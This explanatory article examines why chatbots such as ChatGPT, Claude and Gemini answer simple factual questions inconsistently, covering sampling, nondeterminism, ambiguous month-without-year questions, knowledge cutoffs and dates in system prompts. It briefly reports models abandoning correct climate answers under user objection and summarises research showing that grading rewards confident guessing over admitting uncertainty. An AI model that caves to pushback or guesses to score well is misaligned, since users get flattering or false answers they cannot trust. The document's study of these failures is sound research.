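# Inconsistent chatbot answers to simple factual questions, and what they show about a model's grasp of the world

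## What counts as an inconsistent answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. They sometimes give conflicting answers to a simple factual question, occasionally within a single reply. When asked in January 2026 whether 2027 is next year, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered, "No, 2027 is not next year." Later in the same reply, it gave the date as January 15, 2026, identified 2027 as next year, and withdrew the "No".

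Landymore (2026) recorded that exchange in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, an article for the news site Futurism, along with a similar one from ChatGPT running OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Google's Gemini 3 answered correctly, but Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, did not. One version gave next year as 2028 and the year after that as 2027, and another gave the current year as 2025.

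A model is consistent if it gives the same answer to the same question, whatever the wording or setting. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct. A model that gives the same false answer every time is perfectly consistent but inaccurate.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Developers train a model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, they run a vast body of text, including Wikipedia, through the network. The network processes and produces text as tokens, each a word or part of one, and at every point it predicts the next token. The training software compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the right token a little more probable. Anything the model has learned about the world is stored in those parameters, but not as a list of facts in plain words.

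Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. People, or models standing in for them, rate its answers, and training adjusts its parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. Reasoning models are trained further to write out intermediate steps before answering. Many products let users turn this reasoning on or off.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends, and cutoffs differ even between models from the same company. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. If asked about an event in October 2025, Fable 5 may answer correctly while Haiku 4.5 guesses.

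A model answers from its context, which is all the text it receives before it answers, including earlier turns of the conversation and instructions that the user never sees. The network uses this context to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the context and runs the network again for the next one. This loop doesn't delete earlier tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already output "No" before it output the date, so it could then only add a correction.

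Engineers call the draw sampling, and one setting, the temperature T, controls how much chance enters. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose that at a temperature (T) of 1, "Yes" is nine times as probable as "No" and no other token is possible. Two people who send the same question will then get opposite answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Lowering T to 0.5 squares the odds, to 81 to 1, and raising it to 2 takes their square root, 3 to 1. At T = 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer should no longer vary by chance.

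### Why two people get different answers to one question

Some variation remains even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from Thinking Machines, describes a test in which the company's researchers sent Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

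The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the sums, so other people's traffic can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Once Thinking Machines fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The effect is probably slight for a one-line factual answer, but it grows with length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, found it most pronounced in reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can change the written steps that follow.

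Larger differences between users usually come from the context. A reworded question is a different string of tokens and produces different scores, which sometimes changes the answer. Earlier turns in the conversation can also change it. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at UNESCO and University College London objected to correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions. All 15 models gave up a significant share of those answers, most at the first objection. The researchers published no results by model, so users can't tell from the experiment which chatbots are most likely to give way. In Illingworth's own, much smaller test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only one gave way.

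There is also the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before the conversation, which often include today's date. Claude's apps use one in every conversation. Anthropic revises it periodically, but the revisions do not apply to the API, through which programmers use the model. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version per current model, used for some chats without web search. The company does not publish the other versions.

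A system prompt can give a model facts it has no other source for. Willison (2026) quoted a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt about the suspension of two Anthropic models under US export controls from June 12 to July 1, 2026. According to the passage, Claude knows of these events "only from this notice", so a programmer who asks the same model about them without that prompt or web search should expect a different answer. Anthropic also warns Claude in the prompt that users can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier replies may come from a model with a different knowledge cutoff.

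Web search adds the pages it returns to the model's context. In February 2025, AI Overview's answer to the query "is tripe kosher" was that it depends on the religion of the cow. A commenter on *AI Overview jokes* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traced the line to a joke on the Tripe Marketing Board's website. Reasoning also changes the context, because the model's intermediate steps become part of the text from which it produces the answer.

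Finally, two people may be using different models under one product name. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, from autumn 2026, ChatGPT runs GPT-5.6 Luna for free users, GPT-6 Sol for subscribers whose plans include it, and GPT-6 Astra at the highest setting on some of those plans. When subscribers on the $200 plan reach the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6.

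### Wrong, unstable, contradictory, or read differently

People tend to file every odd reply under "inconsistency", though the word covers at least four situations that call for different explanations.

A wrong answer may still be entirely consistent. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September 2026 clip in which ChatGPT's Voice mode said that "seventeen" has three e's. The chatbot kept giving that count even though the user objected repeatedly and it spelled out the word with all four e's.

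An unstable answer changes when somebody repeats the same question. Which chemical elements end in "um" but not "ium"? AI Overview answered at one point that aluminum was the only one, and at another that there were none, as Language Log found in February 2025. (Platinum and tantalum are among those it missed.)

A contradiction is a pair of statements that cannot both be true. When asked whether 2027 is next year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered no, then gave 2027 as next year in the next sentence. A model's answers can contradict each other even if it answers each question the same way every time. For example, it could always answer one question by stating that Anna is older than Ben, and a separate question by stating that Ben is older than Anna. Repeating either question would never reveal the contradiction.

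In the remaining situation, the model's answer is sensible but fits a different reading of the question from the user's. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. When asked the question in the title, GPT-4.1, OpenAI's model of April 2025, answered "yes" with a probability close to 100%. The natural answer today is "no", but the question doesn't name a year, and "yes" was correct for eight Decembers.

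### Whether the model has the fact

A model might give any of these replies because it lacks the fact, has the fact but fails to retrieve it, or has answered a question the user did not mean to ask. How far the inconsistency counts against the model's grasp of the world depends largely on which of these explanations is correct.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but fails to retrieve. They gave each model the original article up to the point where the fact appears. If the model then supplied the fact in more than half of its gradable responses, they counted the fact as encoded, meaning stored in the parameters. They counted it as known only if the model passed the same threshold on each of four questions, which covered two phrasings and both directions (where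 Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club).

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning and 11–12% with reasoning. A strong model's error on a well-documented fact is therefore more likely a failure to retrieve it than a failure to encode it. Requiring a model to pass all four questions makes retrieval failures appear more common than a single question would. Developers probably favor Wikipedia as training text, so models may have encoded a smaller share of the facts about obscure subjects.

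Calderon and colleagues also deliberately excluded misreadings from the experiment by discarding every fact with a question that had several possible answers. Ordinary questions are not filtered this way. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) drew 1,000 questions from a standard collection. Annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous, with an average of more than four readings each. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014, and the answer to "Who was the president?" depends on the year.

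The ten models in that study, none newer than GPT-4.1, nearly always answered ambiguous questions directly. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on only about 5% of them. When Su and Cardie asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized the ambiguous ones, often 60–80% of them. But the same models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of that success did not come from telling the two apart. Still, models of that generation, at least, seem to choose one reading by default without saying so, which can look exactly like ignorance from the outside.

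Repeating a question helps to tell the possibilities apart, but only partly. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) sorts a model's knowledge by its average accuracy over repeated answers: "missing" at 0.20 or below, "confused" between 0.20 and 0.80, and "mastered" for the rest. This works for answers that vary, but not for GPT-4.1's reply about Obama, which is the same every time and scores either 1 or 0 depending on which December the examiner meant. A better check in that case is to name December 2020 in the question, since a correct answer would show that the model already had the fact.

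### What one screenshot can settle

People shared the "seventeen" clip as evidence about GPT-6 because the chatbot in it claimed to run on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that Voice mode still used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can hand a question to a stronger model but had not done so in the clip. Release notes published four days earlier (OpenAI, 2026) describe the same arrangement. A chatbot's statement about its own identity is weak evidence of which model produced an answer, but screenshots often contain no better evidence.

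A posted answer is a single sample of what the model might say. If a wrong answer has a probability of 1% and a million people ask the question, about ten thousand will see it, and they are the ones likely to post it. Someone who defends the model by asking once and getting the right answer has not refuted them.

Later fixes make the record even less clear. Android Authority (2025) reported on May 30, 2025 that AI Overview, which had been getting the current year wrong, now got it right. Google told the site that it uses such examples to update its systems. Correcting one example does not prove that the underlying fault is fixed, and in January 2026 AI Overview was again a year behind. The models themselves also change. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 62% fewer responses with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant on its internal set of financial, medical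 and legal prompts.

A proper test records the exact model version, the date, the full context including the system prompt, the temperature, and whether search and reasoning were on. It keeps every answer, including the unremarkable ones. It also needs many runs, because a model that gives a wrong answer 30% of the time still has about a 6% chance of answering correctly eight times in a row.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer consistently when only the wording of a question changes. They had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases and threw out those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They kept the rest only if two automatic checks confirmed that the paraphrase asked for the same information. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92–98% of cases. The researchers ran 13 named models with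 random sampling off. They gave each model one score for the questions it got right in at least one wording and another for those it got right in every wording. The difference between the two scores is a fair first estimate of the knowledge that a model has but does not reliably produce, though one right answer among several can also be a lucky guess.

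## Questions that name a month but no year

People who ask what happened in June without naming a year nearly always mean the most recent June. GPT-4.1 often answers for a different year, as it did with Obama's presidency. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, the LessWrong post that reported that answer in autumn 2025, lists four questions that omit the year, along with the model's most probable answers. Each prompt also told the model to answer with a single word or, for the question about Germany, with only the name.

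| Question | GPT-4.1's answer | Years for which it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December? | Yes | 2009 to 2016 |
| What was the social status of the Black population in Alabama in June? | Enslaved | Up to 1864 |
| Were any mammoths still alive in December? | Yes | Up to about 2000 BCE |
| Who ruled Germany on the 7th of December? | Adolf Hitler | 1933 to 1944 |

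For the latest December or June, all four answers are wrong. (Germany's chancellor on December 7, 2024 was Olaf Scholz.) Each is right for a different year, and no two are right for the same year. So the model has the relevant facts here, but it assumes a different year each time, and its answers don't mention the assumption.

The poster found that any month gives the same result, and that replacing Obama with George Washington does too. In *Links For October 2025*, a roundup on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander (2025) called the mammoth answer a "strange exception" because models usually handle the unstated assumptions that conversation depends on very well.

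The poster saw similar answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, but ran few systematic tests, so the comparison between models is mostly an impression. GPT-4o, the oldest of the OpenAI models, usually guessed as a person would. GPT-4.1 usually didn't, and GPT-5, set to reason as little as possible, did so even less often. GPT-5 was also much more likely to reply "Unclear" or "Year?", which the poster considers the best possible behavior under a one-word limit. Without counts, we can't tell whether GPT-5 also gave fewer historical answers.

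### How a date or a place suggests a year

The date in the question about Germany is a clue, because December 7 is the anniversary of Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, which brought the United States into the Second World War. To see whether the day mattered, the poster asked GPT-4.1, "Were the people ruling Germany on the 7th of December nazis?" The model gave "yes" a probability of 100%, but only 20% when the 7th was changed to the 12th.

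In any given year, the correct answer is the same for both days, so the drop must come from the year that the day suggests, not from anything the model knows about German governments. The poster guesses that the model assumes the user meant 1941 and forgot to type it. The poster also allows for a simpler explanation, that the model learned a pattern linking the date to the war, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

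GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. With minimal reasoning, it answered "yes" about 50% of the time for both the 7th and the 12th, but much less often for the 4th. If Pearl Harbor were the only clue affecting its answers, the rate for the 12th should have been close to the rate for the 4th. The poster tried no other days.

People also infer a year from a famous date. One commenter gave the example "Who attacked America on September 11th?", which people take to be about 2001, not last September. That makes "Adolf Hitler" the least strange of the four answers. Another commenter, on reading the post's title, took "December" to mean December 2016, when Obama's successor had been elected but had not yet taken office. The word "still" probably helped, since it suggests the answer was in some doubt at the time. The poster didn't survey people, so the claim that humans assume the latest month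 rests on common sense. It is surely right for most everyday questions, but less certain for questions like these.

A place name can also affect which year a model assumes. The poster asked for a photo-like picture of the social status of Black people in Louisiana in June, then made the same request for Michigan. Judging from the images, the poster thought that models might assume a year around 1950 for Louisiana but not for Michigan. One pair of prompts judged by eye is weak evidence, but it shows why assuming a year could matter outside trick questions. Depending on the state they named, users who never mentioned the past could get a picture of it.

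A second LessWrong post, *Why does ChatGPT think mammoths were alive in December?*, includes a similar case that doesn't involve a month. Its writer told ChatGPT about an art project that needed 13 stars, and asked whether an American flag would have 13 stars to cut out. The one-word answer was "Yes" for 13 stars but "No" for 12, 14, 15 and 48, although today's flag has 50 and would supply any of those numbers. The model seems to have answered as if the flag had to have exactly the right number of stars. The United States flew 15-star and 48-star flags for decades each, but the original 13-star flag is much better known. As with December 7, the model seems to have answered for the most famous period.

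The writer attributes most of these answers to GPT-4, but identified the model by asking ChatGPT which model it was. The writer acknowledges that GPT-5 may have produced a few of them.

### The one-word limit

Several readers objected that a model that must answer with a single word can't ask which year the user means, or say that the question is unclear, without disobeying. One commenter concluded that the tests mostly show how highly developers rank obedience to instructions. That is a fair point about the four answers in the table, though GPT-5 kept to one word by answering "Year?"

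The fault also appeared when the poster allowed GPT-4.1 a full sentence on Alabama. Two of the three published answers placed the month "during the era of segregation" and described discrimination and disenfranchisement. The third used the word "historically" and mentioned the Jim Crow era, the decades of legally enforced segregation that ended in the 1960s. When limited to one word, the same model had answered the same question as if the month fell before 1865.

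The full-sentence answers at least name a period, which gives the user a chance to notice the assumption, but a full sentence also left room for a better answer. The poster thought these answers could still mislead, and objected that the one with "historically" suggests there is something special about Junes.

ChatGPT did no better on mammoths when it had no limit. Asked "Were mammoths alive in December?", it said yes and added that they lived in places where December "was part of their natural environment". The second post's writer then asked in slang, "No cap, were mammoths still alive in December?" ChatGPT first discussed what "December" might mean, took it to mean the last few thousand years, and again answered yes.

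### Training text without dates

The poster's first hypothesis is that the training text usually lacks the date needed to interpret a month named without a year. Someone who reads "in June" in a Reddit comment can see when the comment was posted, and so knows which June it means. A model in pre-training usually gets only the words. Across millions of documents, "in June" refers to events from many different years, and most of them aren't marked as recent or old. The convention that a month without a year means the latest one depends on when the text was written.

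This probably makes the convention harder to learn, but uncertainty about today's date, which is a real but separate fault, can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1's training text runs well past the end of Obama's presidency, so whatever today's date is, the latest December must fall after he left office and the answer must be "no". The same reasoning applies to the questions about slavery and mammoths. A model with only a rough idea of the present therefore has enough information to answer three of the four questions correctly.

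One commenter imagined a game in which you get newspaper cuttings from a fictional world with a 14-month calendar, are told that world's current date, and must say who was king in a certain month. The commenter expected to make many mistakes, but not to forget that the question means the most recent month of that name.

The poster also noted that older models learned from undated text too, yet don't seem to have had this problem. "Older models" here means little more than GPT-4o, which is too little evidence for a trend. But unless OpenAI changed how it dates its training text between the two models, GPT-4o's better answers suggest that something more than missing dates leads GPT-4.1 away from the ordinary reading.

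Another commenter wondered whether developers had done this on purpose. A model whose training text ends in February can't report on May of the same year, so a general answer about the month might seem more useful than none. The commenter asked Claude "What happened in May?" and then "What happened last May?", and got nearly the same reply to both. That result is equally consistent with a deliberate choice and an accident of training.

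### Rewards for guessing

A model that notices the missing year could ask for it, but models often guess instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason. It traces hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, to both stages of training.

Pre-training leads to errors on facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling rules from examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for such facts, under simplifying assumptions. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed.

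"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example from May 2025. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the day and month of co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn.

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the tests developers use to measure progress discourage this. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language version of the argument, points out that even a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". This kind of grading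 gives no credit for asking for clarification either. Kalai and colleagues conclude that models are always in "test-taking" mode.

OpenAI also published figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

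The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model gains by answering only when it is more than 90% sure.

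The LessWrong poster thinks training of this kind is probably behind the month answers. It fits one part of the behavior, since a model that has learned to always give an answer will not ask "Which year?" GPT-5 asks this more readily, which is consistent with the high share of questions gpt-5-thinking-mini leaves unanswered, although the two are different models.

Kalai and colleagues' theory is an imperfect match in other ways too. It explicitly leaves out ambiguous questions, such as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Whether that answer is an error depends on what the user meant, but their definition of an error considers only the prompt and the response. The pattern of answers is also different. DeepSeek-V3 hadn't learned the birthday and gave a new date each time, whereas GPT-4.1 put nearly all of its probability on one answer, which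 looks more like a consistent interpretation of the question than a blind guess.

As the poster noted, a reward for guessing doesn't explain which guess the model makes. "No" is also a guess, and for most people who might ask about Obama, it is a better guess than "Yes".

### A question from an exam

If a model answers as though it were taking a test, its guess may depend on what kind of test the questions seem to come from. One commenter thought some of the questions read like a high school history exam. A student who saw "Who ruled Germany on the 7th of December?" on a US history exam would also write "Adolf Hitler", because those exams mention Germany and that date together mainly in connection with World War II.

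The commenter suspected that newer models have had more training with automatic graders, and that a prompt demanding one word or one sentence looks like part of that training. The model would then look for the answer that an exam's marking key would contain. The commenter called the idea very speculative, but supported it with GPT-5's written reasoning on the Alabama question. GPT-5 considered 1865, the census of June 1, 1860 and the civil rights confrontations of June 1963. It suggested that the question might come from a trivia dataset, and later that it might be a crossword clue. It settled on "enslaved" without considering the current year.

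This explanation accounts for more than the others do. It predicts that December 7 should affect GPT-4.1's answers more than December 12 does, and it explains why the model would choose a famous year over the latest one. If the guess about automatic graders is right, it would also explain why a newer model could do worse than an older one.

The exam explanation fits the Obama and mammoth answers less well. A question about whether Obama was "still serving" in an unspecified December is unlikely to appear on an exam. The slang question about mammoths doesn't resemble an exam question at all, yet ChatGPT still answered "yes", though it was probably running a different model. A better test would be to ask GPT-4.1 the Obama question during an ordinary conversation, with no length limit. If the exam explanation is right, "no" should become much more common.

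The oddness of the questions also matters, because nobody needs to ask whether mammoths were alive last December. A listener who assumes that the speaker is being sensible will look for some other meaning, and it is reasonable for a chatbot to do the same, since people constantly test it with riddles. On this view, the misleading question is more at fault than the model. The poster replied that this doesn't explain the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, since both models received the same odd questions.

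### "There was some December when"

"Yes" is also correct if the question is read as a logician might read it, as asking whether mammoths were alive in any December, since they were alive in very many. The ordinary reading is about only the most recent December. The poster speculated that training on mathematics and code makes models more inclined to read unclear questions in the logician's way.

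The best evidence comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which displayed its reasoning on the mammoth question. The reasoning began well, by considering whether the user meant any December or a particular one, and noted that the phrasing "leans towards a specific year". It then abandoned that distinction and treated the question as whether the species had "generally overlapped with December". After a brief search to check this conclusion, Gemini answered "Yes". When the poster challenged this reading, Gemini offered one alternative, that the user wanted to know whether a mammoth was alive in the final December before the species died out. The published reasoning never mentioned the most recent December. The poster began to doubt how well such models can work out what another person has in mind.

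So the logical reading fits what Gemini wrote much better than it fits GPT-4.1's answers. The Nazis held power every December from 1933 to 1944, so a model that was checking for any such December should say "yes" to both the 7th and the 12th, but GPT-4.1 fell to 20% on the 12th. The logical reading also doesn't settle the answer to "Who ruled Germany?", since anyone who has ever ruled Germany in December would be an equally good answer.

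ChatGPT's answers about the flags support the same conclusion, because there was once an American flag with 15 stars and another with 48. So does the mammoth question in *Why does ChatGPT think mammoths were alive in December?*, where the answer switches to "No" when the question is about "mainland mammoths", even though they also lived through thousands of Decembers.

The writer attributes the answers to a widely reported discovery. Mammoths survived on Wrangel Island, off the coast of Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago, long after they had vanished elsewhere. A Google News search turned up more than 100 results about the discovery, and many readers will have seen the line that mammoths were still alive when the Egyptians built the pyramids. On this account, a model trained on all those articles strongly associates "mammoths" with "still alive", and the question triggers that association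 unless it includes the word "mainland".

To support this, the writer asked about other extinct animals, including Steller's sea cow and a goat-like animal from around the mammoth's time, and ChatGPT correctly answered "No" for all of them. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the post describes those questions as being about "last December" but doesn't quote them. If the prompts contained the word "last", they didn't test the missing year. The question about mainland mammoths is better evidence because the post quotes it in full.

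In both the popularity and exam explanations, the model fills the gap with whatever its training text most often connects with the words in the question, whether that is Pearl Harbor, the 13-star flag or Wrangel Island. Only the exam explanation requires the prompt to look like a test. The popularity explanation therefore fits the mammoth example better, but it doesn't obviously explain why GPT-4.1 should answer differently from GPT-4o.

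### When the model has the date

Some of these failures disappear in a chatbot's own app. One reader of *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* could not reproduce any of them with Claude Sonnet 4. Another asked the same model the Alabama question with web search off. Claude took "June" to mean June 2025, as a person would, and replied that it had no specific information about changes that month because its knowledge ended in January.

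The poster had used Claude without a system prompt, and even then only some of the questions produced odd answers. The system prompt in Claude's app includes today's date, which another commenter pointed out would affect the replies. The date is the most likely reason for the difference, but the prompt also contains many other instructions. To confirm this, someone would have to ask the questions again with only the date added.

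A date in the context may also explain why the two posts conflict. In the first, GPT-5 was less likely than GPT-4.1 to answer as a person would. In the second, GPT-5 correctly answered nearly every question that GPT-4 had failed. But the first post used GPT-5 with as little reasoning as possible, while the second used it in ChatGPT, where OpenAI controls the hidden instructions and the amount of reasoning. Either difference alone could change the answer.

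Neither post covers a model newer than GPT-5, so they don't show whether GPT-6 or the current Claude models still do this. Anyone who repeats the questions should ask them both with and without a date in the system prompt. A model might answer correctly in an app only because the operator supplied the date, and a programmer who uses the same model without the date could still get an answer that has Obama as president.

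## Chatbots that deny the present date

A model can work out that Obama is no longer president without knowing today's date, but other simple questions depend entirely on the date. A model has no clock, so it must rely on its training text and any date in its context.

### "Is it 2025?"

On May 28, 2025, the technology site Android Authority reported that Google's AI Overview gave wrong answers to the search "Is it 2025?" According to the site's follow-up article, *Google's AI Overview now correctly answers it's 2025* (2025), its staff had repeated the search several times and got different wrong answers.

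Search Engine Land's *Is it Tuesday?* (2025), published on Thursday, May 29, gives more examples. One AI Overview contradicted itself about whether it was 2025. Another cited "a calendar" and gave the date as May 28, 2024. When asked "Is it Tuesday?", AI Overview gave the right date but called it a Wednesday, and cited Google's homepage as its source. It answered "Is it Friday?" correctly. The errors in the year, the day of the month and the weekday varied between answers, so a single out-of-date calendar can't explain them all.

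Google corrected its answer to the 2025 question within two days and said it was working on an update for "this type of issue", but the error returned in the first days of January 2026, when an X user posted an overview which said that next year was 2026, not 2027. Google then seems to have switched off the overview for that exact question, as Storyboard18's *Google AI Overview wrongly states 2026 is next year, Elon Musk reponds* (2026) noted on January 7. But adding the words "AI Overview" to the question still produced the same wrong answer. Google's AI Mode, a separate chatbot-style search that ran on Gemini 3, got similar questions right.

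An overview that gives the current year as 2025 and next year as 2026 has one fact wrong, the current year, and the rest follows from it. Landymore recorded an odder version in mid-January, which described 2027 as "two years away from the current year (2026)". "Two years away" was correct in 2025, so the model seems to have combined last year's answer with this year's date. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a milder form of the same error. Both had the right date but answered "No" at first, then took it back.

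Some evidence suggests that AI Overview was still making the mistake months later. AIChief's *Google AI's Temporal Glitch*, a short item that credits The Verge, describes overviews that sometimes put 2027 two years away. The item is undated, but it mentions Google's trouble with searches for the word "disregard", which began in late May 2026. The overviews also cited old Instagram and Reddit posts that made fun of the same wrong answer. If the model drew on those posts, they may have helped the error persist.

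AI Overview's accuracy on a standard factual test rose from 85% in October to 91% in February 2026, according to a New York Times analysis covered in Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*. A test like that probably wouldn't detect the calendar errors, because test writers tend to avoid questions whose answers change every day.

### How far behind a model starts

Developers need months to train and test a model after collecting its text, so every model is out of date when it is released. The comparison *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (June 2026) lists two cutoffs for each Claude model, the end of its training text and an earlier date up to which its knowledge is reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are July 2025 and January 2025. In January 2026, that model denied that 2027 was next year. Its reliable knowledge ended a year earlier, when "no" was the right answer.

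Training data contains relatively little about the months just before the cutoff because people go on writing about events for years. Text collected in July 2025 contains far more about the summer of 2023 than about June 2025. A model trained mostly on older accounts will tend to give older answers, even when its training data includes newer ones.

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) measured this lag in LLaMa2, a Meta model with a cutoff of September 2022. They assembled 20,148 questions that each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023, such as who holds a certain title. They asked these without naming a year and compared the model's answers with the correct ones for each year. The answers matched 2019 best, about three years before the cutoff. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the training text covered recent years less, but left that for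 later work.

LLaMa2 had learned more recent facts than the ones it gave in its answers. Zhao and colleagues trained it further on questions paired with their 2022 answers, without mentioning a year. They chose questions that the model could already answer correctly at least some of the time. Its score for 2022 then rose by up to 62% on new questions. The extra training didn't include the answers to these questions, so it must mostly have changed which year's answer the model gave.

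In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found a cause in the training text. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which month's version each model predicted most easily. RedPajama, an open model, was trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia but predicted the 2019 versions most easily. New crawls of the web also pick up old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers try to remove duplicates but miss copies that differ by a few words, and the old versions can outnumber the new one.

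Three models trained on the Pile, an older public collection of text, showed no such lag. The Pile includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and the models fitted that month's versions best. So a developer can probably reduce the lag by giving recent text more weight, at least for a source with dated versions, like Wikipedia.

Newer models have the problem too. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, with search unavailable, and looked for the date at which the answers suddenly got worse. They also asked some models for their own cutoff.

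| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Answers get worse | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | November 2024 | Late 2024 | November 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |

Both models gave a cutoff at least a year earlier than their knowledge of the news suggested. GPT-OSS-120B may have repeated the most familiar date, since September 2021 was the cutoff of early versions of ChatGPT and many web pages mention it.

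Claude Sonnet 4's answers averaged 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic added only limited text from the middle period to the training data. But the model also declined to answer more often about events in that period (47% of the time, up from 29%), so part of the drop may reflect caution about recent events rather than missing knowledge.

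### What a date in the system prompt changes

Most chatbot operators try to prevent this error by telling the model the date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Stanford researchers van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They measured the year a model treats as current in two ways. They asked for the year directly, and they also gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "In 2024 there", to see whether it continued with "was" or with "is" or "will". The year implied by the model's choice of tense is the first one for which the present or future tense is more likely than the past.

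Before post-training, the grammar of 13 open models implied a year within about 10 months of the end of their training text, on average. The researchers measured the stated year at that stage for only two of these models, and both stated years that were much further off. The smaller one, OLMo2-1B from the Allen Institute for AI, had training text running to December 2023, but its answers to ten prompts averaged 2011 and varied widely. After the first round of post-training, whose data mentioned 2023 many times, it gave 2023 every time.

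These results complicate the idea that a model has a single default year that lags behind its cutoff. In LLaMa2, the facts lagged by about three years. In OLMo2-1B, the verb tenses hardly lagged, but the stated year lagged by more than a decade until post-training corrected it.

van Adrichem and colleagues then put "The current year is" and a year into the system prompt, for every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B that they had trained with such prompts stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched only 1.7% of the time. The larger Qwen3.5-27B always stated the right year, and its tenses matched for 53.3% of the years. None of the other models they tested got above 40% on tense. Retraining on text with shifted dates, and editing the network's parameters directly, also failed to move both measures together.

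A model can therefore state the date it has been given and still produce text that fits another year, much as ChatGPT and Claude did in January 2026. The date in a system prompt makes "2026" a very likely answer to "What year is it?", but the first word of a reply to "Is 2027 next year?" also depends on what the model learned from text written in earlier years, when 2027 was further off. Claude reached the right conclusion after it had written out the date.

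The comparison has limits because the Stanford study included no questions about next year, and its models were small compared with ChatGPT or Claude. Most of the 351 test years were also far from any date an operator would supply. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, OLMo2-1B used tenses that fit that year. Models may handle a gap of a year or two better than the 1.7% figure suggests.

If this explanation is right, the fix is for the model to state the date before it answers. A user can prompt this by asking, "What year is it, and is 2027 next year?" A reasoning model can also state the date in its intermediate steps.

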